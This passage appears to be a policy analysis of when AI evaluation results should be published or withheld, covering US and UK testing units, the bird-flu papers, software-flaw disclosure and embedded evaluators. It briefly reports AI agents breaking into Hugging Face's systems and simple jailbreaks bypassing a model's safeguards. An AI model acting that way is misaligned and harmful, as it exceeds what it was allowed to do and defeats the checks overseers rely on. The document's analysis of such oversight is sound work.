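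The administration has also used the timing argument with its allies. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got access. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. UK AISI had published its results on Mythos Preview in April but could not do the same for the newer model without access, so a rule about who tests first can also reduce what the public learns.

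### Tests that stop working

Publishing the questions can ruin a test, since models may learn the answers from the web. A developer might also deliberately train a model on the questions, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. Replacing the questions takes time from scarce experts, and most readers do not need to see them all. This is one of the best arguments for withholding, but it supports withholding only the test materials, not the scores.

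When questions are kept secret, outsiders cannot find the faulty ones. The STREAM reporting standard calls for a published example question and an independent reviewer, which would reduce this problem.

An evaluator may also want to keep its questions secret from the developer whose model it is testing. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot involving Google and AVERI, an auditing organisation, in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Google DeepMind staff expect hiding prompts to matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST is developing similar methods with OpenMined for cases where intellectual property or national security prevents the parties from sharing a model or a benchmark. If these methods work at scale, an evaluator could use the same secret test on many companies' models and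 still publish every score.

### Competitors who speed up

Rivals who see a result on an unreleased model learn that a stronger product is coming. A developer that discovers it is behind may rush its own release and spend less time on safety. Governments may react in the same way to evidence that AI makes a new weapon practical. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for redacting METR's report on its research speed.

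The case for withholding is strongest for details of how a company made progress. It is much weaker for a finding that a model already on sale has a certain ability, because competitors can buy access and test the model themselves. For an unreleased model, an evaluator could announce only that it has passed a high threshold, then publish the scores at launch.

Secrecy may also make a race between AI companies worse. Companies that cannot see their rivals' results may assume they are further behind than they are. A legislature that wanted to slow the race would need evidence of how fast the companies are moving, and the companies hold most of that evidence.

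### Trade secrets and voluntary testing

CAISI can test unreleased American models because developers voluntarily give it access. If its reports exposed a company's methods, or produced damaging headlines just before a launch, the company might delay access to its next model or refuse it. The government and the public would then both know less than they do under secrecy. Congress accepted similar reasoning in 2002, when it exempted from FOIA companies' voluntary reports on weaknesses in power grids and pipelines.

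The developers' behaviour gives this argument only limited support. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with the unit after it published results on their models in late 2024. In a policy blueprint dated 2 June 2026, when the White House was restricting CAISI, OpenAI called for it to have more resources and responsibilities (examined in Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the unit was capable of sophisticated testing, according to the Hindustan Times.

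A company can defend CAISI without asking it to publish. The unit has published little that could embarrass an American company, so nobody knows how developers would react to a series of unfavorable reports. But some companies want the government to be more open about its own part. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported that by July, technology companies and policy groups were worried about the government's lack of transparency.

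The argument does not apply to open-weight models, which CAISI can download without anyone's consent. It also weakens if the law requires developers to admit outsiders. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which from 2028 will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. Those audits will check compliance and may not test for dangerous capabilities, but developers will not be able to avoid them by withdrawing cooperation.

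### Harmless facts in combination

Officials have argued since the 1980s that individually harmless facts can reveal a secret when someone combines them. Suppose a rule covers models whose cyber scores reach a classified threshold, and the government publishes every model's score and a list of the covered models. If a model that scored 55% was not covered and one that scored 60% was, readers would know that the threshold lay between those two figures. Neither the scores nor the list would reveal this alone, but if the government published only the list, a developer could still help readers locate the threshold by publishing its own score.

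Shevlane and Dafoe give a related reason for looking beyond a single document. They advise researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" instead of defending a risky paper, as they often do, by pointing out that it adds little to what others have published or soon will. An evaluator could likewise consider what would happen if every testing unit published the same kind of detail.

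Without some limit, this reasoning would bring back the vague categories of the 1980s. An official who relies on it should be able to name the facts and the secret they would reveal. In the example, withholding either the list of covered models or the exact scores near the threshold would be enough.

Combining facts also helps people check the government's work. CAISI's two July reports list different scores for GLM-5.2 on the same browser benchmark, and readers could notice the difference only because both reports were public.

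### Mistakes and weak tests

An agency may never find out that a test is wrong if nobody outside the agency can examine it. METR caught the survey error in Anthropic's February risk report only because it could see unpublished evidence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the government's classified process also has the same authorities set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, so no outside party with the right expertise can catch their errors.

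As an alternative to publication, the Defense Department could appoint federally funded research centres to assess the standards, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes. Reviewers with clearances could find many technical mistakes without revealing anything to an attacker. But the public would have to trust both the reviewers and the department that chose them.

Secrecy can also conceal that a test is poor or barely exists. Albergotti wrote in Semafor that readers shouldn't fear the government was hiding the ball, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He compared AI safety to aviation in the 1920s, when decades of regulation and engineering still lay ahead. If he is right, the secrecy protects little, and people may assume that a government test means more than it does. Transformer made the related criticism that the American system for vetting models has little influence over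 real outcomes.

CAISI's two July reports are evidence on the other side, since they gave enough detail for outsiders to see the quality of the work and its limits. They aren't evidence of how good the NSA's classified tests are. Officials could rightly object that disclosing a particular gap, such as a kind of intrusion that the testers always miss, shows attackers where to look. But publishing the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the margin of error wouldn't do that, and readers need those figures to recognise a weak test.

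### Warnings for defenders and buyers

People who protect computer networks need to know what attackers' tools can now do. Hickok expects developers to learn how their own models scored in the classified process, while many security staff at critical infrastructure companies will not. Buyers also need warnings, which Senator Ted Budd gave as a reason for letting CAISI publish.

Officials can answer that they warn the most important defenders privately. Early access can be very useful to the organisations selected. Landolt and colleagues cite Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. But a small hospital or a town's water company is unlikely to be a trusted partner. American allies may also be left out, since Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government would qualify.

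The value of a public warning depends on what defenders already know. By mid-2026 it was widely known that the leading models could hack. A more specific finding is more useful. For example, CAISI found that attackers could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's model far more easily than agents built on American models, and a company can respond by choosing another model or limiting what its agent may do.

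### Rules that outsiders cannot see

Londoño argues that government evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If officials withhold the criteria and the results, outsiders have to take the word of the White House and the company. Users harmed by a model would also find it harder to tell whether they had set it up badly or the developer had missed a flaw.

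Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), compared the framework with banking in ARI's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret*. He said that outside auditors must understand how regulators define a violation, and that customers must know their banks face strong standards. The comparison is a better argument for publishing the rules than for publishing every result. American bank regulators publish their rules but keep examiners' ratings of individual banks confidential, partly because a bad rating could start a run. Medicines and cars, which Hickok and Albergotti both mention, are better precedents for releasing results.

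Secrecy is easier to defend when an independent body can see what is withheld from the public. Democratic oversight can take place in private, as it largely does for intelligence agencies. But Hickok points out that the June order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office.

Hidden criteria also make it hard to tell whether officials treat companies fairly. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it apparently acted on another company's tip about a loophole in the models' safeguards, according to the Brennan Center. The department may have had a good reason, but, as the Cato Institute (2026) objected, no one outside knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Other developers could not learn how to avoid the same restrictions, and customers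 could not rule out a political motive.

Smaller companies have another complaint. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, objects that only a handful of large firms will know the standards and be able to act on them.

Publishing more results would not by itself prevent favouritism, because officials can also misuse publication. An agency could seriously harm companies it disliked by releasing only their bad scores. CAISI's public record is already lopsided, since most of its reports on named models concern Chinese ones. Companies are better protected if the agency publishes the same kinds of information about every model it tests, whatever the result.

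### The arguments at each level of detail

Most of the arguments for secrecy apply to only part of a report, and many of them expire.

| Level of detail | Best reason to withhold | When that reason weakens | Case for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | It would reveal an unannounced product | The developer announces the model | Strong but brief |
| Verdict | It would be the first proof that a new kind of harm is possible | Others demonstrate the same thing | Usually weak |
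| Scores | With other facts, they would reveal a secret threshold | Officials change or publish the threshold | Weak, except near the threshold |
| Method | It would reveal elicitation techniques or gaps in detection | The techniques become common, or the testers close the gaps | Strong for some passages |
| Materials | They would provide a working attack or spoil the test | Users install the patch, or the evaluator retires the tasks | Strong |

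In the invented report, the unit has little reason to hide its verdict or the score of 18 out of 50 once the model is on sale. Readers also need the model version, the number of attempts and the state of the safety filters, none of which would help an intruder much. The unit should report the two flaws to the software makers at once, but publish them only after most users have installed the patches, because attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit within hours. It can keep the 50 tasks secret for as long as it wants to reuse them.

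A model's release is not always a good deadline for publishing a withheld evaluation result. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or may never sell it, so waiting for release could postpone a warning indefinitely. Meanwhile, the model could cause harm or speed up the company's research.

If the same unit tested whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, more of the report should stay private. Defenders would have no quick remedy, so a successful protocol might remain hazardous for decades. Even the overall result could be sensitive if it showed for the first time that a particular route worked. The unit could leave out the pathogen and the step involved and still report that the model had given novices substantial help. Anthropic did roughly this when it reported its uplift study of Claude Opus 4.

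Officials will sometimes be unsure whether withholding a result is justified. They can publish a withheld result later but cannot recall a published one, so real doubt is a reason for a short delay. But the result loses value as they wait, because new models appear every few weeks and a warning is of little use to a business that has already built its systems on the model.

By this standard, the June instruction to CAISI was too broad, because the good security arguments apply to particular passages and often only for a limited time. It was hardest to justify for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and test.

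## Do controls on unclassified information work?

Controls on unclassified information can delay harm, which is valuable when somebody uses the time to fix the problem, but there is little evidence that they do more. Auditors have mostly checked whether people follow the rules, not whether the rules prevent harm. The best-known attempt to withhold dangerous scientific details, in 2011 and 2012, ended with journals publishing them. The evidence is better for software flaws, where researchers have measured how publication affects patching and attacks.

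### What would count as success

A control works if it prevents harm, or delays it long enough for defenders to prepare, without causing greater harm by keeping information from legitimate users. Keeping every AI evaluation result secret would prevent most leaks, but hospitals would not learn which models attackers can easily hijack.

Controls can fail because people break them, or because they achieve little even when everyone obeys. Suppose an official pastes the transcript of the invented network-intrusion test into a public chatbot, leaking the two unpatched flaws it describes. Better training might have prevented that. But if everyone protects the transcript and a criminal finds the same flaws with another model, the agency needed a faster patch, and training would not have helped. An audit of how staff handled the transcript could catch the official's mistake but not the criminal's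 discovery.

Secrecy can also look successful when nobody would have misused the information. If an agency withholds a score and then sees no attack, it has learned very little about whether withholding the score helped.

### How well people follow the rules

Compliance with the rules on controlled unclassified information (CUI) is patchy. Half of federal agencies had not finished a CUI policy by September 2024, and some Pentagon documents had incomplete markings.

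In *Defense Cybersecurity* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) analysed the Defense Department's own data on about 2,900 computer systems that held CUI. More than 90% had authorisation to operate. Reported compliance with security requirements associated with the department's certification programme, CMMC, was between 70% and 79%.

Contractors have had similar problems. *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses*, a 2023 special report by the Pentagon's inspector general, drew on five audits from 2018 to 2023 and found that contracting officials had repeatedly failed to set up ways to verify that contractors met the security requirements for CUI. The audits covered selected contractors, so they do not give a failure rate for the whole industry.

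None of these figures measures how much harm the controls prevented. Poor compliance limits what a control can achieve, but even perfect compliance would not prove that the control was useful, because a thief can still steal a correctly marked document, and a document with a missing banner may never leak. The GAO's 2006 count of 56 designations has the same limitation, since it indicates how confusing the labels were but not what the confusion led to.

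### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills them when it does. By February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all the patients had caught it from poultry. Scientists did not know whether the virus could ever spread easily between people.

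Two teams with US government funding studied this in ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Each team produced an altered virus that passed through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Fouchier announced his team's result at a conference in September 2011, before any official had considered restricting it.

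#### The request to remove details

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the two manuscripts. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, to report the main finding but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments.

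Of the five levels of detail, the board wanted to publish the verdict and withhold much of the method. But flu researchers and health officials had a legitimate use for the missing details, and there was no workable system for giving them access. American and Dutch export rules were one obstacle to creating such a system, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

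Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported that the World Health Organization advised full publication in February 2012. In late March the NSABB met again to consider revised manuscripts, new non-public data, and a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

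NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board's majority thought Fouchier's mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The majority also thought the data might help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that American secrecy could damage international cooperation on flu.

The six dissenters believed that the altered virus was as dangerous as its parent strain and that others could use the paper to do harm in the near term. They doubted that the paper would help health officials soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. All eighteen advisers had the same manuscripts, but the two sides disagreed about the biology as well as how much risk to accept.

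#### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government did have legal power, and it required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the paper to *Science*, an American journal. If he had published without one, he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to The Trench, a site on chemical and biological weapons policy.

Fouchier applied for the licence under protest, and the government granted it in late April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in September 2013. In mid-2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling because Erasmus already had its licence and therefore had no case. Van der Bruggen (2015) noted in *Gain-of-Function Debate* that the legal basis for requiring licences for such papers therefore remained unclear.

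#### What the delay achieved

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that spring, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about six months after the board asked for cuts. Nobody had broken the controls, since the journals had waited for the board's advice and Fouchier had got his licence. The controls delayed publication but did not keep the methods secret.

The scientists used the time to clarify their results. They and their colleagues also paused this type of experiment in January 2012, at first for 60 days and eventually for a year. In March the US government adopted a policy under which agencies would assess the risks of such research before funding it. The NSABB also favoured early review, because the dangerous knowledge already exists by the time a manuscript is ready.

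No public evidence links an attack or outbreak to either paper. The majority may have been right about the danger, or nobody with the necessary skill may have wanted to misuse the work. Nobody can tell which from this case, because there is no way to observe what would have happened if the journals had removed the methods.

### How publication changes patching and attacks

Software flaws are easier to study because there are thousands of them, and researchers can compare flaws that became public at different times. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, and from the security site SecurityFocus. It estimated that disclosure made a software maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Keeping a flaw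 secret can therefore leave users exposed for longer, because the maker is under less pressure to fix it.

Disclosure also helps attackers. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that secret flaws attracted fewer attacks on average than flaws that were public and patched. When a patch revealed a previously unknown flaw, attacks rose sharply before declining, so users who had not installed the patch were in more danger than before.

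*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) searched data from 11 million computers for software flaws that attackers had used before public disclosure, and found 18. Attackers had typically used them for about ten months before disclosure, and afterwards the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Secrecy had apparently kept many attackers from using the flaws, though it had not stopped the skilled ones who already knew of them.

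AI is making the period after a fix is published more dangerous. Mozilla publishes changes to the source code of its Firefox browser before it ships them to users, so an attacker can learn about a flaw from the fix instead of finding it independently. In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and colleagues reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had used these published fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

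AI helps defenders as well. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. These counts don't measure how long each fix took to reach users.

### How soon someone else finds the same flaw

A secret flaw can become known without a leak if someone else finds it. Before the latest AI models, this was fairly uncommon. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined over 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including browsers and Android, and put the figure at 15% to 20%. Many researchers were already searching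 these programs for flaws, which may explain the higher rate.

These rates may now be too low, since many people can use the same capable model to examine the same code. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is a rough guide to how quickly a skill spreads. Developers of closed models can monitor users and block suspicious accounts, but they cannot do this for a model that people run on their own computers.

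Estimates of this lag in cybersecurity are fairly close:

- Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it at six to seven months. Their analysis for Epoch AI, a research group, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index of cyber skills.
- UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives four to seven months for two earlier open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.
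- Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The groups tested different models in different ways, so Epoch AI's slightly longer estimate does not show that the gap widened between July and October. Estimates also varied within UK AISI's own tests, where GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on 70 short tasks but nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack. UK AISI considered the longer figure weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

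#### A head start in practice

Defenders had such a gap in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a selected group of them instead of releasing it to everyone. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months after the announcement, these Anthropic researchers judged that GLM-5.3 was similarly good at building complete attacks. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

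Anthropic has a commercial interest in comparing a free rival unfavourably with its own models. But CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI published that assessment on 17 September, after its Kimi K3 report and three months after the White House reportedly told it to stop reporting on named Chinese models.

The defenders' head start came from restricting access to Mythos Preview, not from hiding its test results. Anthropic had announced what the model could do, and UK AISI had published the model's scores, so everyone, including attackers, could read about its abilities.

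The lag between closed and open models does not reliably predict how long a particular flaw will stay secret. An attacker might find it sooner by misusing a closed model, and intelligence agencies may already know of it. It may also stay secret longer, because people who download a capable open model may never use it to search the program that contains it.

### How long a secret protects people

Keeping a software flaw secret protects people only until somebody else finds the flaw, the information leaks, or users receive the fix, whichever comes first. The illustrative figures below assume that a government unit privately reports a flaw to the software's maker on day 0, and that somebody else finds it as soon as open-weight models catch up.

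If the repair takes 90 days and the lag is six months, the repair comes first, so secrecy protects users for as long as they need it. Other assumptions give different results.

| Assumption | All users protected | Attackers know of the flaw | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair in 90 days, six-month lag | Day 90 | Day 183 | 0 |
| Users take nine more weeks to install the patch | Day 153 | Day 183 | 0 |
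| The same, but with a four-month lag | Day 153 | Day 122 | 31 |
| Nine weeks to install, and the patch reveals the flaw | Day 153 | Day 90 | 63 |
| Repair in 90 days, but the flaw leaks on day 30 | Day 90 | Day 30 | 60 |
| Repair takes a year, six-month lag | Day 365 | Day 183 | 182 |

The nine-week installation time comes from estimates Landolt and colleagues used in their game. If the patch reveals the flaw, attackers can work from the patch, so faster installation helps but a longer lag does not.

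The date of rediscovery is uncertain, so suppose it is equally likely on any day, with an average wait of 183 days. The probability that the flaw stays secret for *t* days is then *e* to the power of −*t*/183. If the repair takes 90 days, the flaw has about a 61% chance of staying secret until then and a 39% chance of being found first. The chance of being found first is 15% for a 30-day repair and 86% for a one-year repair. If leaks are also possible, with an average wait of two years, the chance that the flaw gets out within 90 days rises from 39% to 46%.

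For comparison, the older rate of 15% to 20% a year implies a chance of only about 4% to 5% over 90 days, so keeping a secret for that long was fairly safe. It would be risky if AI has cut the average wait to six months, but nobody has yet shown that it has.

The calculation requires a date by which the problem will be fixed, so it does not apply to a test score, which nobody can patch, or to a dangerous biological protocol if no vaccine or treatment is expected.

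### When the first repair fails

The illustration also assumes that the patch works. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues tested how well AI systems attack and repair software whose flaws were not public. Some of the five software environments they used contained real flaws that they had privately reported and that nobody had yet patched.

Each AI system had three hours to build an attack or write a repair. A repair had to stop the attack and keep the program working. Fixed tests, not another AI model, scored each attempt from 0 to 1. Across seven systems, repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. The two scores measure different tasks, so the gap between them does not directly measure which side has the advantage.

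The researchers also checked whether stopping one attack made the software safe. After a defender had blocked the original attack, another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. In a separate contest, attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which defenders changed the code.

The intervals included unfinished work, and many came from the same continuing sessions, so 18% is not the failure rate for finished patches. Attackers in the contest could read each patch, and they also won if the patch broke the program, so the contest does not show that AI defenders almost always lose. But the results are a good reason not to publish attack details as soon as the first patch passes its test.

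#### What the researchers withheld

Heldt and colleagues published anonymised results and the scripts for analysing them, so readers can recompute the tables. They withheld the software's source code, the attack instructions, the patches and the full records of what the AI systems did. They also replaced the names of weakness types in the nonpublic software with group numbers. Other researchers can ask for controlled access.

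The researchers kept some details secret because the flaws were still dangerous and future models might learn the answers from published tasks. As a result, outsiders cannot rerun the tests from the public files. The study shows that researchers can publish scores without publishing a usable attack, but it did not try to measure how many attacks the secrecy prevented.

Keeping tasks private for the second reason can be worthwhile even if it never stops an attacker. Evaluators can check whether it works by comparing a model's results on public and private tasks of similar difficulty.

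### What other researchers release

An agency gains little by withholding a technique if others publish something equally useful. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 research papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents able to carry out cyberattacks.

| What the papers did with the agent | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Released the code | 21 | 39% |
| Printed attack prompts but did not release the full code | 6 | 11% |
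| Withheld the code or limited access for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Did not mention availability | 23 | 43% |

Researchers acknowledged in 57% of the papers that others could misuse their work, but reported a concrete measure to reduce that risk in only 15%. By contrast, 91% of the papers described protections for the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated environment.

Happe and Cito left out benchmarks and capability evaluations, so their figures do not describe how evaluators publish test results. They also did not measure whether criminals used any of the released code. But their audit weakens the case for withholding a general technique that already appears in public code. Withholding the details of a particular unpatched flaw is easier to defend, since releasing a general-purpose agent does not disclose where that flaw is.

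Publication elsewhere can also end a legal control, as it did in the case of *The Progressive*.

### What nobody has measured

When secrecy keeps a criminal from learning of a flaw, the attack it prevents rarely leaves a record. Public breaches are easier to count, which can make secrecy look less effective than it is. Officials can also overestimate secrecy if they credit it for every month without an attack.

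None of the studies described here measures the effect of withholding an AI evaluation score. The software studies concern specific flaws that an attacker can use, and the bird flu dispute concerned laboratory methods. A score such as 18 out of 50 contains neither, so evidence from those cases does not automatically apply to scores.

An agency could run a small experiment with scores that reviewers consider safe to publish, releasing a randomly chosen half immediately and the rest after three months. It could then compare how often attackers took up the models in each group, and how often buyers avoided them or added safeguards. The effect on attackers might be too small to detect, because they can test models themselves. The effect on buyers would be easier to measure, through surveys and purchasing records, and would show some of the harm that secrecy causes.

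The halt at CAISI is a poor substitute for such an experiment. Officials did not choose at random which results to withhold, and CAISI still published some assessments. Any change in attacks since June could also have come from the new models themselves.

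## Which publication rules would suit AI evaluation results?

A public summary that omits some details suits most AI evaluation results, provided that the developer does not make the final decision on what to omit. It can give buyers and network defenders a verdict and scores without disclosing a working attack. The main alternatives are full publication, a fixed delay, a classified report to Congress, a new secrecy law, and a rule that officials must either classify a result or leave it unrestricted. Some of these would work better as part of a rule on public summaries than on their own.

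### Publishing everything by default

Under this rule, an evaluator publishes all five levels of detail unless it can justify leaving something out. JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, already makes open release a condition of submission so that other people can repeat the work, according to Maple and colleagues. Senator Ted Budd made a weaker request in June, when he urged the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

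The main weakness is that published tests soon become less useful as models learn them. Maple and colleagues cite a study called BenchRisk, which rated most public benchmarks close to zero for how long they stay useful. Supporters of openness can answer that evaluators should write new questions for each round, and a tool called JBDistill already regenerates jailbreak prompts for this purpose. New questions would keep the tests useful, but they would not make it safe to publish the two unpatched flaws in the invented report.

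### A public summary with restricted details

MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, used this approach for its jailbreak results. Its team treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged each one by the worst realistic harm, not the typical harm. For each category of harm, the team considered how severe and widespread the damage could be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the content had lawful uses. It also considered how skilled the likely attackers were and whether they lacked information or physical materials, since publishing helps an attacker less if materials are the main obstacle.

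Developers could stop MLCommons from publishing a model's results only if the model's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking. The team published results for all eight models.

A publisher that releases only a summary can hide an awkward result among the restricted details. To address this, MLCommons keeps the full evidence for authorised auditors. Maple and colleagues also recommend outside verification and timestamped submissions, which could help settle later disputes about what the evaluators found.

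MLCommons had the advantage of testing models that anyone could download. Evaluators who want to study an unreleased model need the developer's permission, so they have to negotiate the terms of publication before they start.

### Terms for evaluators inside a company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms for that negotiation. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's offices. The public might then learn nothing about the review, learn only that it took place, or receive a summary or a detailed report. Announcing only that a review took place is risky, because readers may assume the developer passed.

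For summary and detailed reports, the paper discusses four terms:

- Time-limited review gives the developer a set period to point out factual errors and request redactions, so it cannot delay a report indefinitely by failing to reply.
- Editorial control lets the evaluators decide what the report says.
- Limited grounds for redaction let the developer remove only information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else. The evaluators can tell readers whether a redaction affects their conclusions, and can publish any unresolved disagreement.
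- An exit clause lets the developer block the findings altogether, but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the review.

An exit clause might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the findings that readers most need. Charnock and colleagues want guarantees that developers cannot block findings, which an exit clause would defeat. They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. After each report, the developer would reply publicly, listing the recommendations it will adopt and explaining why it has rejected any others.

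Evaluators could still tell some people about a danger that is redacted from a published report. If a company failed to act on a serious finding, the evaluators could take it to the company's board. In exceptional cases they could send a largely unredacted report to a government body, though Charnock and colleagues expect companies to resist this while the assessments are voluntary.

### Amodei's rule on unfavourable findings

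The limits on redaction resemble a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September, Amodei (2026) committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to hosting embedded evaluators, who could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

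Amodei argued for involving outsiders because, although Anthropic's own safety reports are long, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that lists the proposals, companies would have to disclose serious incidents to the public but could give sensitive material to evaluators or regulators without publishing it.

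A passage can be both commercially sensitive and unfavourable, which is a problem for the September rule. The developer in the invented report could call the score of 18 out of 50 a commercial secret before the model's launch, and nobody could prove that it was withholding the score out of embarrassment. The rule would probably also have allowed Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November report on the company's research speed, because Anthropic gave commercial reasons for them.

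Evaluators can reduce the problem by telling readers when a redaction matters, as METR did. It would be better for an independent reviewer to read each disputed passage and decide whether the developer's reason is good enough. Neither Amodei's rule nor the terms in the embedded-assessments paper would necessarily provide such a reviewer.

### What the companies have agreed to so far

The negotiations have been harder than the public promises suggested. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

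Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval rights over whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

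OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

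Apollo is also not allowed to publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation requirement prevents Apollo from publishing one employee's mistaken remark as fact, but it could also keep an accurate warning out of the report.

Evaluators may limit what they publish even when their contracts let them say more. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two groups stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they told readers that they had not wanted to deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted and redacted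 the report.

Evaluators may also be too close to the companies they examine. Hot Air objects that Anthropic has financial and personal ties to the likely evaluators. Charnock and colleagues accept that conflicts of interest are a danger, and suggest that evaluators disclose them and wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed. They argue against excluding everyone with past connections, because too few other people have the expertise.

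### Publication after a fixed delay

The model for a fixed delay is the usual 90-day deadline for publishing software flaws. The main advantage of a fixed delay is that publication needs no one's permission. If such a rule had bound CAISI, the White House could have postponed publication of CAISI's assessments, but to block it, the White House would have had to grant an exception or change the rule.

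A single publication deadline cannot suit every part of a report. A deadline that gives users time to install a patch is too late to help a buyer choosing a model this month and far too early to release a dangerous biological method.

Supporters can answer that the deadline should depend on the danger. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators recommend a period for fixing each problem and then check whether the developer has fixed it. An agency could tie publication to the end of that period.

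### A classified annex for Congress

Congress often requires agencies to send it an unclassified report with a classified annex. Doing the same for AI evaluations would address Merve Hickok's complaint that the June executive order did not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. It would also let legislators see results without asking developers for them, which November's order on contractors has made harder.

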